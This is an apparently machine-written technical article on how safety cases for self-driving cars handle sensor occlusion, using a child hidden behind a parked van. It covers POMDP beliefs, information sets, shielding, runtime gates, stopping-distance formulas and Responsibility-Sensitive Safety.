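# Safety cases for self-driving decisions when sensors cannot tell situations apart

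## Safety cases and the limits of what a car can sense

A self-driving car steers and brakes on the basis of sensor readings, and the same readings can come from situations that call for different driving. Suppose such a car is doing 40 km/h down a residential street and comes up to a van parked at the kerb. Its cameras, its radar and its lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) pick up the rear and side of the van, the road surface and an empty lane. There may be nobody on the far side of the van. There may also be a child standing just past its bonnet, about to cross. The van blocks the view of that spot, so the readings come out the same either way. (Feet sometimes show under a high chassis, and radar can bounce beneath a vehicle. Assume that neither helps here.)

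The car still has to act in the next second, and the company that built it has to persuade others that what it does is safe enough. Companies make that argument in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Spots like the one beyond the van make a safety case hard to write because the engineers have to defend an action without being able to say what was there.

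### From the sensors to the brakes

The software between a car's sensors and its brakes runs in stages, which *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) names as perception, prediction, planning and control. The sensors pass on raw measurements, such as pixels, radar returns and laser distances. Perception turns these into a list of objects, each with a type, position and velocity, and often a map of the ground that is free to drive on. Prediction estimates where each object may go over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control turns those into steering angles and brake pressure.

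On the street with the van, perception reports one stationary van and a clear lane. Prediction has only the van to work on and predicts that it will stay put. The planner will then hold 40 km/h unless its developers have provided for hidden people. None of these stages has malfunctioned. A stage can also pass on something plainly wrong without malfunctioning. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists missed objects, "ghost" objects that do not exist and predicted paths that nobody takes as examples of such output insufficiencies. Later stages have little to correct them with beyond what they have stored from earlier moments.

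Some developers train one neural network to do several of these jobs at once. This makes the stages less distinct, but the network still starts from the same sensor readings, which do not include the child.

### Why different situations give the same reading

The van is a case of occlusion, where an object or the shape of the road blocks a sensor's view of a region. A blind bend or the crest of a hill has the same effect. Another viewpoint helps, whether from a sensor mounted elsewhere or from the same car a second later, but a sharper camera in the same place on the roof does not.

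Even with a clear line of sight, limited range and resolution can make different situations look the same to a sensor. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that sensors have finite range and that some radar pulses never produce a return. A pedestrian far down the road covers few pixels and reflects few laser pulses, and at some distance she gives the same reading as a post. Noise makes this worse. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) mentions radar ghosts and cameras blinded by direct sunlight, both of which occur in sensors that are working as designed. In these cases, a better sensor or a shorter distance would make the situations distinguishable.

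Sometimes the readings do differ, but the perception software discards the difference by giving different scenes the same label. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus, which has a pivot in the middle. Its software detected both halves of the bus but tracked only the front half, and the robotaxi drove into the back half. In another of their cases, a robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of her, and then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her underneath. In the bus crash, at least, the car had detected the necessary information but had not passed it to the planner.

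What counts as an observation depends on which component is deciding. For the planner, it is the output of the perception system. *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations* (2026) works out the mathematics for an extreme case, in which an observation reveals only the class that the true state belongs to. If the class has one member, the observation identifies the true state. If it has more than one, as "van, lane clear" does, the decision-maker has only the class and a probability distribution over its members.

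The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) addresses the limits of perception in the vocabulary of its road-vehicle standard ISO 21448. According to a note there, a complete and objective scene exists only in simulation, and a car or a human driver perceives an incomplete and possibly mistaken projection of it.

### State, observation, belief

In decision theory, the *state* is how things truly are: the car's position and speed, the van, and the child if there is one. An *observation* is what the decision-maker receives, and the *history* is the sequence of past actions and observations. Under *partial observability*, the observations do not determine the state, so the decision-maker can use only the history to choose an action.

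The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP ("Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action). Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, define it by these parts:

- a set S of states, a set A of actions and a set Ω of observations;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′ after action a in state s;
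- observation probabilities P(o′ | s′, a), the chance of receiving o′ once the action has led to s′;
- an initial distribution b₀ over the states;
- a reward for each state and action, with a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count.

A *belief* b is a probability distribution over the states given the history so far. After action a and observation o′, Bayes' rule turns it into a new one:

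b′(s′) = P(o′ | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ η

The sum runs over all the states the world might have been in a moment ago. The number η is the total probability of receiving o′, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Lauri and colleagues note that the belief is a sufficient statistic of the history, meaning that it keeps everything in the history that bears on the current state. The belief stays the same size as the history grows.

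If we ignore the car's own motion, the van example needs only three states: *empty* (nobody there), *hidden* (a child is beyond the van) and *in the lane* (the child has stepped out). The car can hold its speed or brake. A hidden child steps out with probability 0.1 in each half-second, whatever the car does. *Empty* and *hidden* always produce the observation "van, lane clear", and *in the lane* always produces "pedestrian ahead". The starting probabilities are 1 per cent for *hidden* and 99 per cent for *empty*. All these numbers are invented.

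Half a second later, just before the next reading, the model assigns 99 per cent to *empty*, 0.9 per cent to *hidden* and 0.1 per cent to *in the lane*. The reading is "van, lane clear", which rules out a child in the lane, and rescaling leaves about 0.9 per cent on *hidden*. The probability of *hidden* has dropped a little because a child who was going to step out might have done so by now. After ten clear readings in a row, it is down to about 0.35 per cent, and the car, at 40 km/h, has travelled about 55 metres.

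The *information set* contains all the true states consistent with everything observed and done so far. Here it starts with *empty* and *hidden* and still contains both after ten clear readings, even though the belief has shifted by a factor of nearly three. Engineers use the information set when they want a guarantee for every possible case and the belief when they want to bound the frequency of collisions. These choices can lead to quite different driving.

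The information set is also called the belief support, meaning the states with a probability above zero. The two are the same only if b₀ gave some probability to every state that could really be the case. Suppose the developers never thought of hidden children and set the probability of one to zero. Bayes' rule then keeps it at zero after any number of readings. When a child does appear, the model has assigned the observation a probability of zero, so η is zero and the formula requires dividing by zero.

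A car's actions can change what it is able to observe. Lauri and colleagues describe a car at a junction without traffic lights slowing down to find out what the pedestrians and other vehicles intend. Moving towards the centre line beside the van would bring some of the hidden strip into view. Until then, the car's history is the same with or without the child, so its policy (its rule for choosing actions) gives the same response. *Global Coherence* (2026) shows in general form that this is acceptable only if at least one action is valid in both cases.

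People can easily confuse what the car observed with what was really there, especially after an accident, when everybody knows what was there. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) avoid this confusion when they analyze software that checks proposed actions. They separate the full physical history, including true states, from the part that the checker can observe, and they base every statistical statement about the checker on the observable part. A safety argument about the van needs the same care. It should use the rule "the car slows when a parked vehicle hides ground from which a child could step out", because no car could follow the rule "the car brakes when a child is behind the van".

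### What a safety case contains

The most widely used definition of a safety case for self-driving vehicles comes from UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision. It defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible, and valid case that a system is safe" for one application in one environment. Koopman and Widen trace this wording to Def Stan 00-56, a British defence standard. UL Standards & Engagement announced the third edition of UL 4600, which added trucks, in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

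Wagner and Carlan break a safety case down into claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them. For the van, a *claim* might be that the car does not hit pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles. This rests on the narrower claims that the planner treats hidden ground beside a parked vehicle as possibly occupied, and that the car can stop in time at the speed it then chooses. The *evidence* could be simulation runs for the planner's behaviour and braking tests on a track for the stopping distance. The *argument* is the reasoning for why these results together support the claim. An *assumption* is something the argument relies on without proving, for instance that no pedestrian moves faster than a certain speed or that the tyres have a certain grip.

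A good argument can fail without being changed if one of its assumptions stops being true. Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if its premises give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. With wet leaves on the road, the stopping argument is still valid but no longer sound. Wagner and Carlan therefore attach measurements called safety performance indicators to the claims. Evidence supports a claim and is mostly gathered before the assessment, whereas an indicator is meant to show that a claim may be false. For the van, one indicator would be a count of pedestrians who came out faster than the assumed limit.

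For a car, the "environment" in the definition is its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to drive itself. If that domain includes streets with parked vans and pedestrians, it also includes pedestrians hidden by vans, even if its written description doesn't mention them. Koopman and Widen add that a pilot can decide not to fly into a storm, but a car without a driver has to keep to its domain by itself. It also needs a safe response when a change such as fog suddenly puts it outside that domain.

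UL 4600 leaves a lot to whoever writes the case. By Koopman and Widen's reading, the author even has to define what "safe" means for the vehicle and then show that the vehicle meets the definition. The older definition in ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic systems in cars, is narrower. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) quotes it as an argument that the safety requirements for an item are complete and that evidence from development shows them to be satisfied. A great deal then hangs on the word "complete", since a car can meet every requirement on a list that never mentions hidden children. (What a full case looks like, and what regulators ask for, comes later.)

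### Faulty parts, and sound parts that cannot see

ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. In Koopman and Widen's summary of the standard, a malfunction is a failure or unintended behaviour measured against the design intent. Examples include a lidar with a cracked lens and a processor that corrupts its memory. The lidar that cannot see through the van is not malfunctioning, because its designers never intended it to do so. Replacing it would not help, and it would pass a self-test. According to the introduction to ISO 21448, the ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended functionality is safe and addresses deviations from it. ISO wrote ISO 21448, which covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), for the hazards that remain in systems free of such faults. The first cause on its list of examples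 is the inability to perceive the environment correctly.

ISO calls the underlying weaknesses functional insufficiencies and divides them into two types. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's limited range. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the developers asked for. Either can lie dormant until a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, the circumstances around one road sign on a motorway cause an emergency braking system to mistake the sign for a vehicle ahead and brake hard.

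Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, apply these terms to a hypothetical case almost identical to the van scene, in which a pedestrian is about to step out between two parked vehicles. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to brake in time. The triggering condition is the presence of a pedestrian in the occluded area. They identify the insufficiency as the car's inability to predict correctly what occluded pedestrians will do, rather than the sensor's blocked view, and trace it to a specification that did not mention occluded areas. That diagnosis seems more useful because developers cannot build a lidar that sees through vans, but they can add hidden areas to the car's model of the world and require the car to respond to people who may be in them, as Nolte and colleagues propose. If the perception software is a trained network, the proposal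 also includes adding labelled occluded areas to its training data.

The division of labour between the two standards has critics. ISO itself accepts that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, but justifies a separate standard on the grounds that they require different measures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that companies now have to keep two sets of activities and documents consistent, and that it remains unclear how to validate an ISO 26262 safety concept when sensor data is noisy. It also finds ISO 21448 vague on how to turn a risk limit for the whole vehicle into a performance figure for one component. Nolte and colleagues suggest first analysing hazards at the level of the car's behaviour (for example, it passed the van too fast), then determining whether the cause was a broken part, a limited sensor or a gap in the specification.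 Koopman and Widen worry that ISO 21448, although it expects repeated rounds of testing to uncover dangerous scenarios, still assumes that developers can make the specification complete enough before the cars are deployed. Parked vans are an easy case in that respect because drivers already know about them.

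## Choosing an action when different situations look the same

A car's policy chooses the same action in two situations that have produced the same history of observations and actions, even if that action is right for one and disastrous for the other. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) write this as a condition in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*. Let π and π′ be two paths (sequences of true states and actions), and let obs(π) be π with each state replaced by its observation. A policy σ is *observation-based* if obs(π) = obs(π′) implies σ(π) = σ(π′).

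Now write Safe(s) for the set of actions that are safe when the true state is s. With an information set B, the car can be certain of acting safely only if it picks an action from

⋂ Safe(s), taken over all s in B.

A *common safe action* is safe in every state the car cannot rule out. If none exists, any action the car takes could be unsafe. Choosing at random does not help, since a random choice between two actions is certain to be safe only if both are.

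Every pair of states can share a safe action even when no action is safe in all of them. For example, the safe actions might be {a, b} in one state, {b, c} in a second and {a, c} in a third. Any two of these states share an action, but no action is safe in all three. An engineer who compares dangerous situations two at a time can therefore approve a design that has no safe response when the sensors cannot tell all three apart.

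### The van, early and late

Emptying the intersection in the van scene takes a hazard that pulls the other way. Suppose that road spray has covered the car's rear sensors and that a motorcyclist may be riding close behind. If the car brakes hard, the rider will hit it. There are now four possible states, and all of them give the same readings. The car has three manoeuvres: it can hold 40 km/h, ease off gently until it is slow enough to stop for anyone who steps out, or brake hard. The table lists the safe ones at two distances from the spot where the child would step out. (The entries depend on speed, grip and reaction time. That arithmetic comes later, so take them as given here.)

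| True state | Safe at 40 metres | Safe at 12 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in either place | hold, ease off, brake hard | hold, ease off, brake hard |
| Child only | ease off, brake hard | brake hard |
| Rider only | hold, ease off | hold, ease off |
| Child and rider | ease off | none |
| **Common to all four** | **ease off** | **none** |

At 40 metres, easing off appears in every row. If nobody is there, it delays the passengers by a few seconds. At 12 metres, easing off no longer slows the car enough to protect a child, and the only manoeuvre that would protect the child would injure a rider. The car has the same readings and the same four states to consider at both distances, but the sets of safe actions are smaller at 12 metres.

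The car can fail in two ways at 12 metres. If a child and a rider are both present, even a car with perfect sensors would hit somebody, because it is going too fast. If only one of them is present, a car whose sensors could tell which would hit nobody. Even without the "child and rider" row, no action at 12 metres is safe in every remaining row.

Whether an action is safe also depends on what can happen after it. Wan and colleagues call an action *viable* if it breaks no safety requirement now and leaves the fallback manoeuvre feasible. Holding speed at 12 metres hurts nobody during the next tenth of a second, but if a child is there, it may make the fallback manoeuvre infeasible.

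### An older condition from control theory

Control theorists have known the condition since the 1980s. In supervisory control, a supervisor monitors a machine's events and disables some of them to keep the machine within a specification. *Discrete Event Dynamic Systems Supervisory Control* (Lima, 2002) gives the starting point, which is that the supervisor issues the same control action after two strings of events if their visible parts are the same. *Supervisor Localization of Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2015) states this in terms of sets, making the control action depend on an "uncertainty set" rather than on the individual state.

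A specification is *observable* when strings that the supervisor cannot tell apart never require conflicting decisions. Wan and colleagues trace this idea to work including Lin and Wonham's *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988). *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) restates the result that a supervisor that achieves a specification exists if and only if the specification is observable and controllable. A specification is *controllable* when it never relies on blocking an event that the supervisor cannot block, such as a child stepping into the road.

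### When the readings differ a little

Under the older condition, the supervisor either can tell two situations apart or cannot. Real sensors are often somewhere in between, for instance when a child's shoe is visible under the van in some camera frames but not in others. Wan and colleagues derive a limit for such cases in a draft preprint from September 2026.

They measure how different the readings are by *total variation distance*. If P and Q are the probability distributions of the readings in two states, then

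d(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(E) − Q(E)| over all events E.

An event here is anything that the readings could show to be true or false, such as "at least three dark pixels under the chassis". The distance d is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If both states are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guess from the readings is correct with probability (1 + d)/2. A distance of 0.05 gives 52.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing without the readings.

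The limit applies to a *runtime gate*, a component that checks each proposed action before execution and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. Consider an action *a*, such as holding 40 km/h, which is safe in state x (nobody there) and unsafe in state x′ (a child there). Three numbers describe the situation:

- ᾱ is an upper limit on the probability that the gate admits an unsafe action when the state is x′.
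- 1 − β is the required usefulness, the least probability with which the gate admits *a* when the state is x.
- δ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the information the gate receives in x and in x′.

Wan and colleagues prove that

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

Because *a* is unsafe in x′, admitting it there is an error, so the gate does so with probability at most ᾱ. Whether the gate admits *a* depends only on the information it receives, including any random numbers it draws. By the definition of total variation, the probability of admitting *a* therefore differs by at most δ between the two states, so in x it is at most ᾱ + δ. Usefulness requires this probability to be at least 1 − β in x. Hence 1 − β ≤ ᾱ + δ, and rearranging proves the result.

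If δ = 0.05 and ᾱ = 0.01, the usefulness is at most 0.06. A gate that may wrongly let the car hold its speed in 1 per cent of the cases with a child can therefore let it hold its speed in at most 6 per cent of the cases without one. Raising that limit to 90 per cent at the same risk would require a δ of at least 0.89, which means one could guess correctly from the readings whether a child is present 94.5 per cent of the time. With an opaque van, δ is zero and the limit falls to 1 per cent.

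These figures don't depend on how rarely children stand behind vans, because ᾱ is a limit for the state where a child is there. A developer who wants to take that rarity into account has to set a limit on overall risk instead.

Observing the van for longer may not help either. Wan and colleagues analyse the case where readings depend linearly on the state and have independent Gaussian noise. Their upper limit on δ grows with the square root of the number of readings, so a hundred readings raise it at most tenfold. If the two states give the same expected readings whatever the car does to probe them, δ stays at zero however many readings it takes.

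The inequality caps how often the gate can admit an action that is safe in one state and unsafe in the other. If easing off is safe in both states, the gate can admit that proposal every time. The cap also does not apply to the fallback, which Wan and colleagues model as a separate recovery mode rather than a proposal. If easing off is the fallback and the planner keeps proposing 40 km/h, the figures above mean that the car falls back at least 94 per cent of the time on streets where nobody is hiding, which is a nuisance but hurts nobody. Harm becomes unavoidable only where no fallback is safe in both states, as at 12 metres in the table.

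The paper is a draft, but readers can check this theorem in a few minutes. The abstract slightly understates the result by referring to states that "require different safe decisions". The proof needs only one action that is viable in one state and not in the other, which is much more common.

### Computing the safe actions

The table judged whole manoeuvres, but a real planner chooses again several times a second, and checking one state at a time can then go wrong. Suppose the car is 30 metres away and the child and rider are never both present. Holding speed for one more second passes the check in every state, because the car can still brake hard afterwards if a child is there, or carry on as before if a rider is there. A second later, at about 19 metres, the car has the same readings, still does not know which state it is in, and is too close for easing off to work. No action is now safe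 in every state, even though each state on its own still has a safe action.

The check therefore has to run on information sets. It needs a model of which states can follow which, and it works as follows:

1. *Update the set.* After action a and observation z, the new information set contains every state that fits z and that could have followed some state in the old set under a.
2. *Find the lost sets.* Mark as lost every information set that contains a state of harm. Then mark a set as lost if each of its actions could be followed by some observation that leads to a lost set. Repeat until nothing new gets marked.
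3. *Restrict the actions.* In each remaining set, allow only those actions after which every possible observation leads to another remaining set.

In the example, step 2 marks the set at 19 metres as lost. Step 3 then rules out holding speed at 30 metres but still allows easing off.

Bulychev, Cassez and colleagues (2012), in *Controllers with Minimal Observation Power (Application to Timed Systems)*, describe the same construction as a game. The controller picks an action, and an opponent picks the worst of the possible outcomes. Because the controller cannot see the state, they replace this game with a "knowledge game" whose positions are sets of states and in which nothing is hidden. The controller can win the original game exactly when it can win the knowledge game. They assume that the controller can always see whether harm has occurred, which is reasonable for a collision.

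Junges and colleagues can leave out the probabilities because, if two beliefs have the same information set, a policy with no chance of harm exists for both or for neither. In the earlier example, ten clear readings lowered the probability of a hidden child from 1 per cent to about 0.35 per cent. Those readings make no difference to this algorithm, because a hidden child is still possible.

A car that stays parked satisfies steps 1 to 3, so Junges and colleagues also require the policy to reach a goal with probability one, while keeping the probability of ever entering a bad state at zero. Their *winning region* consists of the information sets from which some policy can meet both requirements. A *shield* is a component that blocks any action that could lead out of this region.

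Their small maze shows why the shield needs the agent's history. Three straight corridor cells look identical to the agent. The goal is south of the middle cell, and traps are south of the outer two. An agent that starts in an outer cell has to go north, along the top and down the middle corridor. It must then go south from a cell that looks the same as the one it started in. No rule based on the current reading alone can do that. With the history, the agent's information set contains only the middle cell by the time it gets there, so going south is safe.

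Junges and colleagues prove that every non-empty subset of a winning information set is also winning, so losing information never makes things easier. Joining two winning sets can produce a set that is not winning, because each may need a different policy. For example, "child only" and "rider only" at 12 metres are each winning, but the set containing both is not.

### The number of sets

The difficulty is the number of possible information sets. A group of n states that all give the same observation has 2ⁿ − 1 of them, one for each non-empty subset. Junges and colleagues report that deciding whether a winning policy exists is EXPTIME-complete, which means that the worst cases take time exponential in the size of the model. Tsitsiklis had already found that supervisory control is intractable in general when the supervisor observes the system imperfectly.

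The number of possible information sets depends more on ambiguity than on the size of the model. One of Junges and colleagues' test problems has 8,108 states and 4,172 distinct observations, which allow about 4.4 × 10¹¹ information sets. Another has only 65 states but allows about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ information sets, because its robot can make just four distinct observations.

Junges and colleagues tried working through all the sets with a standard verification tool on 12 instances of six grid-world problems. With limits of 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory, the tool finished only three. Their method grows the winning region backwards from the goal. It uses a constraint solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions) to find simple policies that win from some new set, adds that set to the region and repeats. This finished all 12 instances, in times from 2 seconds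 to about 12½ minutes on one core of a laptop. The region it finds may be smaller than the largest possible one, which would reduce the agent's freedom but not its safety, though Junges and colleagues saw no loss on these problems.

### What the experiments found

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, added such shields to agents that learn by trial and error. They tested the agents on six grid-world problems. In one, a robot has to reach an exit without meeting a faster pursuer that it can see only at close range. With one learning method, the agent broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes per problem without a shield, and in none with one. The unshielded agents still broke the rule after training.

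They also gave some unshielded agents the current information set as an extra input. This often sped up learning, but the agents still made unsafe choices. Step 1 of the algorithm identifies what may be true now, and steps 2 and 3 look ahead.

Removing the shield after the first 1,000 training episodes led to 1,867 violations during learning when it was switched off suddenly, and 27 when it was phased out. So the agents had learned some of the safe behavior the shield enforced, but not all of it.

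*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) applies shielding to a planner that simulates thousands of possible futures before each move instead of learning in advance. In the paper's introductory example, a robot on a slippery grid moves one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. The robot cannot determine whether it is in column 2 or column 3, and there is an obstacle in column 5. The shield blocks a move east because the robot could slide into the obstacle from column 3, even though the move would be safe from column 2.

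The experiments covered nine models, with ten runs of each. The planner without a shield entered unsafe states in all nine, while the shielded versions never did in any model for which a shield could be computed. The comparison slightly overstates the shields' advantage. In the obstacle problem, the penalty for a collision was 5 points and the reward for reaching the target was 1,000, so avoiding collisions did little to improve an unshielded planner's score.

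Shielding sometimes made the planner worse at its task. On one refuelling problem, the planner scored 742 on average without a shield, −262 with a shield that checked only the next move, and 905 with one that also removed unsafe moves from the simulated futures. The first shield did badly because the planner was building plans around moves that the shield would later block.

Sheng and colleagues tried to compute a single shield for each of nine models, but stopped three of the computations when they ran for more than an hour. Splitting the grid into rooms and computing a shield for each room made the computation feasible for all nine models, including one with 1.2 million states. With this split, a position can be classed as having no safe way out when there is one through the neighbouring room.

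The zeros in these experiments are less informative than they look, because the theorems already guarantee them when the model is correct, and the simulated worlds matched the models used to compute the shields. Carr and colleagues show that, for a rule that only forbids harm, the model may include transitions that never happen, and nobody has to know the transition probabilities. But the model must include every transition that can happen. Researchers can list all of these for a grid, but nobody has such a list for a residential street, and Sheng and colleagues leave driving to future work.

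Sheng and colleagues acknowledge another gap in their method. Their planner represents the information set by a sample of states, which can miss a dangerous one. In the van example, where the probability of a hidden child is 0.35 per cent, a sample of 100 independently drawn states would miss the child about 70 per cent of the time. A sample of 10,000, the number they used, would almost never miss the child but would usually miss a state with a probability of one in a million.

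### Three remedies

When fewer and fewer actions remain safe in every situation that fits the sensor readings, the designers can improve what the car can observe, have it act earlier, or accept a stated probability of harm.

**A better observation** splits the information set into smaller ones. In one of Carr and colleagues' runs, the shield had blocked two directions because the pursuer might be there. The robot used its turn to scan the grid, which narrowed down where the pursuer could be. The new observation only has to separate states that call for different actions, so the planner doesn't need to know the colour of the child's coat. Gathering the observation must also be safe in every state of the current set, so the car can't drive up to the van at full speed for a closer look.

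Designers can choose what a controller observes before they build anything. Bulychev and colleagues assign a cost to each possible observation and search for the cheapest selection that lets the controller meet its objective. If a selection works, their algorithm discards all others that cost as much or more. If it fails, the algorithm discards every subset of it, since a controller that observes less cannot do better.

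Facts about the site can rule out some of the possible situations without any sensor. If the operational design domain contains only fenced motorways, the developers may be able to exclude the possibility of a hidden child. Wan and colleagues call this design-time pruning. The safety case then depends on the fence keeping people out, so somebody has to check it for holes.

**Acting earlier** means using a common safe action while one still exists. The car slows down 40 metres from a parked van, so it doesn't need to determine whether anyone is behind it. The algorithm automatically finds the last moment when a common safe action is available, because it forbids every action that would let that moment pass. The drawback is a delay at every parked van, though nearly all of them have nobody behind them. Acting earlier also works only if a common safe action existed at some point and the car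 detects the van before that point has passed.

Some planners work by **accepting a stated probability of harm** instead of requiring that harm never occur. Sheng and colleagues mention planners with a *chance constraint*, which maximize reward while keeping the probability of ending up in a risky state below a set limit. Other planners limit only the average cost, which cannot completely prevent actions that break the limit. With either kind, the belief matters again, and the guarantee is only as reliable as the probabilities in the model.

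The invented figures for the van show how small the number has to be. After ten clear readings, the probability of a hidden child is about 0.35 per cent, and a hidden child has a 19 per cent chance of stepping out in any given second. If the car holds 40 km/h throughout, a child steps out during its last second of approach at about one van in 1,500. At that rate, a car that passes 50 such vans a day would meet such a child about once a month.

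## How speed and braking decide what a car must know

Easing off 40 metres from the van is enough to protect a hidden child, but at 12 metres the car must brake hard. Both facts come from a short calculation of stopping distance, which also determines how much of the road the car must know about. A car that can always stop within the stretch of road it can see is clear doesn't need to know what is standing beyond it.

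### Stopping within the clear distance

Let v be the car's speed in metres per second and b its deceleration under braking in m/s². Let ρ be the delay in seconds between an obstacle coming into view and the brakes taking hold. The car covers vρ metres during the delay. It then brakes for v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, which takes another v²/(2b) metres. If D is the distance known to be clear, the car can stop for anything standing at the end of it as long as

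vρ + v²/(2b) ≤ D.

Solving for the speed gives

v ≤ √(b²ρ² + 2bD) − bρ.

With 15 metres of clear road, braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the speed limit is √151 − 1, or about 11.3 m/s. At that speed the car travels 2.3 metres before it starts braking and 12.7 metres while braking. The table changes one input at a time. All the inputs are illustrative, and braking of 3 m/s² represents a road covered in wet leaves.

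| Clear distance | Braking | Delay | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 5 m/s² | 0.2 s | 11.3 m/s (41 km/h) |
| 15 m | 7 m/s² | 0.2 s | 13.2 m/s (47 km/h) |
| 15 m | 3 m/s² | 0.2 s | 8.9 m/s (32 km/h) |
| 15 m | 5 m/s² | 1.0 s | 8.2 m/s (30 km/h) |
| 7.5 m | 5 m/s² | 0.2 s | 7.7 m/s (28 km/h) |
| 30 m | 5 m/s² | 0.2 s | 16.3 m/s (59 km/h) |

Doubling the clear distance from 15 to 30 metres raises the permitted speed by only 45 per cent, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

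The car also has to know, or assume, how much grip it has. Suppose it drives at 11.3 m/s, assuming it can brake at 5 m/s², but the leaves allow only 3. It then needs 23.5 metres to stop, and passes the 15-metre mark at about 7.1 m/s, or 26 km/h. It is still moving this fast because a braking car loses most of its speed near the end of its braking distance. After s metres of braking, the remaining speed is √(v² − 2bs), so a car halfway through its braking distance still has 71 per cent of its initial speed.

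### When the hidden object moves

A cyclist coming round a blind bend towards the car uses up some of the clear road herself. If she rides at u metres per second and doesn't brake, she covers u(ρ + v/b) metres by the time the car has stopped, and the condition becomes

vρ + v²/(2b) + u(ρ + v/b) ≤ D.

At u = 4 m/s, with the other inputs as in the first row of the table, the car's limit drops from 11.3 to 7.9 m/s. If the oncoming road user is a second car with the same speed, delay and brakes, and both drivers brake, each has only half of the clear distance to stop in. The limit is then 7.7 m/s, as in the 7.5-metre row.

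For a child who steps out from the side, time matters more than distance. Let T be the time from the moment she comes into view until she reaches the strip of road that the car will drive over, and let d be the car's distance from her line of crossing. The car can stop short of her line if vρ + v²/(2b) ≤ d. It can get its front past the line before she arrives if d ≤ vT. A car that is too close to stop and too far away to get past will hit her. No such position exists if the stopping distance is at most vT, which simplifies to

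v ≤ 2b(T − ρ).

The sight distance D has dropped out. If there is one metre between the side of the van and the car's path, and the child moves at 2 m/s, T is half a second and the limit is 3 m/s, a brisk jog. With two metres of space, T is a full second and the limit rises to 8 m/s. So moving over by a metre, where the opposite lane is free, lets the car go more than two and a half times as fast. (This counts only the front of the car. A child can still run into its side.)

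These formulas explain which manoeuvres are safe in the van scene. Easing off here means slowing from 40 km/h to 3 m/s by the time the car reaches the spot. With a delay of 0.2 seconds before braking starts, this takes constant braking of about 1.5 m/s² from 40 metres, 2.1 from 30 metres, 3.4 from 19 metres and 5.9 from 12 metres. If a motorcyclist close behind can cope with braking of up to about 2.5 m/s², easing off works from 40 or 30 metres but not from 19 or 12. Stopping completely from 12 metres takes 6.3 m/s², which is normally possible on a dry road but not on wet leaves. The planners described next, which track hidden road users, repeat this kind of calculation for every known blocked region.

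### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car following another needs less room than a car approaching a wall, because the car in front also takes some distance to stop. The best-known formula for a safe following distance comes from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) made it the basis of a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). In the paper's example, a car in the middle lane of a crowded motorway can do nothing to stop its neighbours from driving into it. Because no car can guarantee that it will never be in a collision, RSS aims for a car that never causes one and allows for other people's reasonable mistakes. The model is meant as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law.

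For a rear car at speed v_r behind a front car at speed v_f, the minimum safe distance is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative. The terms are as follows:

- v_r ρ is what the rear car covers at its present speed during the response time ρ.
- ½aρ² is the extra distance if it happens to be accelerating at that moment, at no more than a.
- (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) is its braking distance from the speed it has then reached, given that it brakes at b_min or harder.
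- v_f²/(2b_max) is the braking distance of the front car if it brakes at b_max, the hardest braking that the rear car has to allow for.

Setting v_f and a to zero gives the earlier stopping distance. Suppose two cars are travelling at 40 km/h, one behind the other, with a response time of 0.2 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 5 and b_max = 8 m/s² (again illustrative). The rear car needs a gap of about 7.8 metres, whereas it would need 15.5 metres for a stationary object.

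RSS classes any shorter gap as dangerous and prescribes a "proper response". During the response time, the rear car may keep accelerating at up to a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Because the front car's assumed hardest braking exceeds b_min, the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped, so the proof only needs to cover those two moments. Induction over successive dangerous episodes then shows that the rear car never hits the front one, as long as everyone keeps to the limits. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this part with a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and found the rule safe and optimal within the model.

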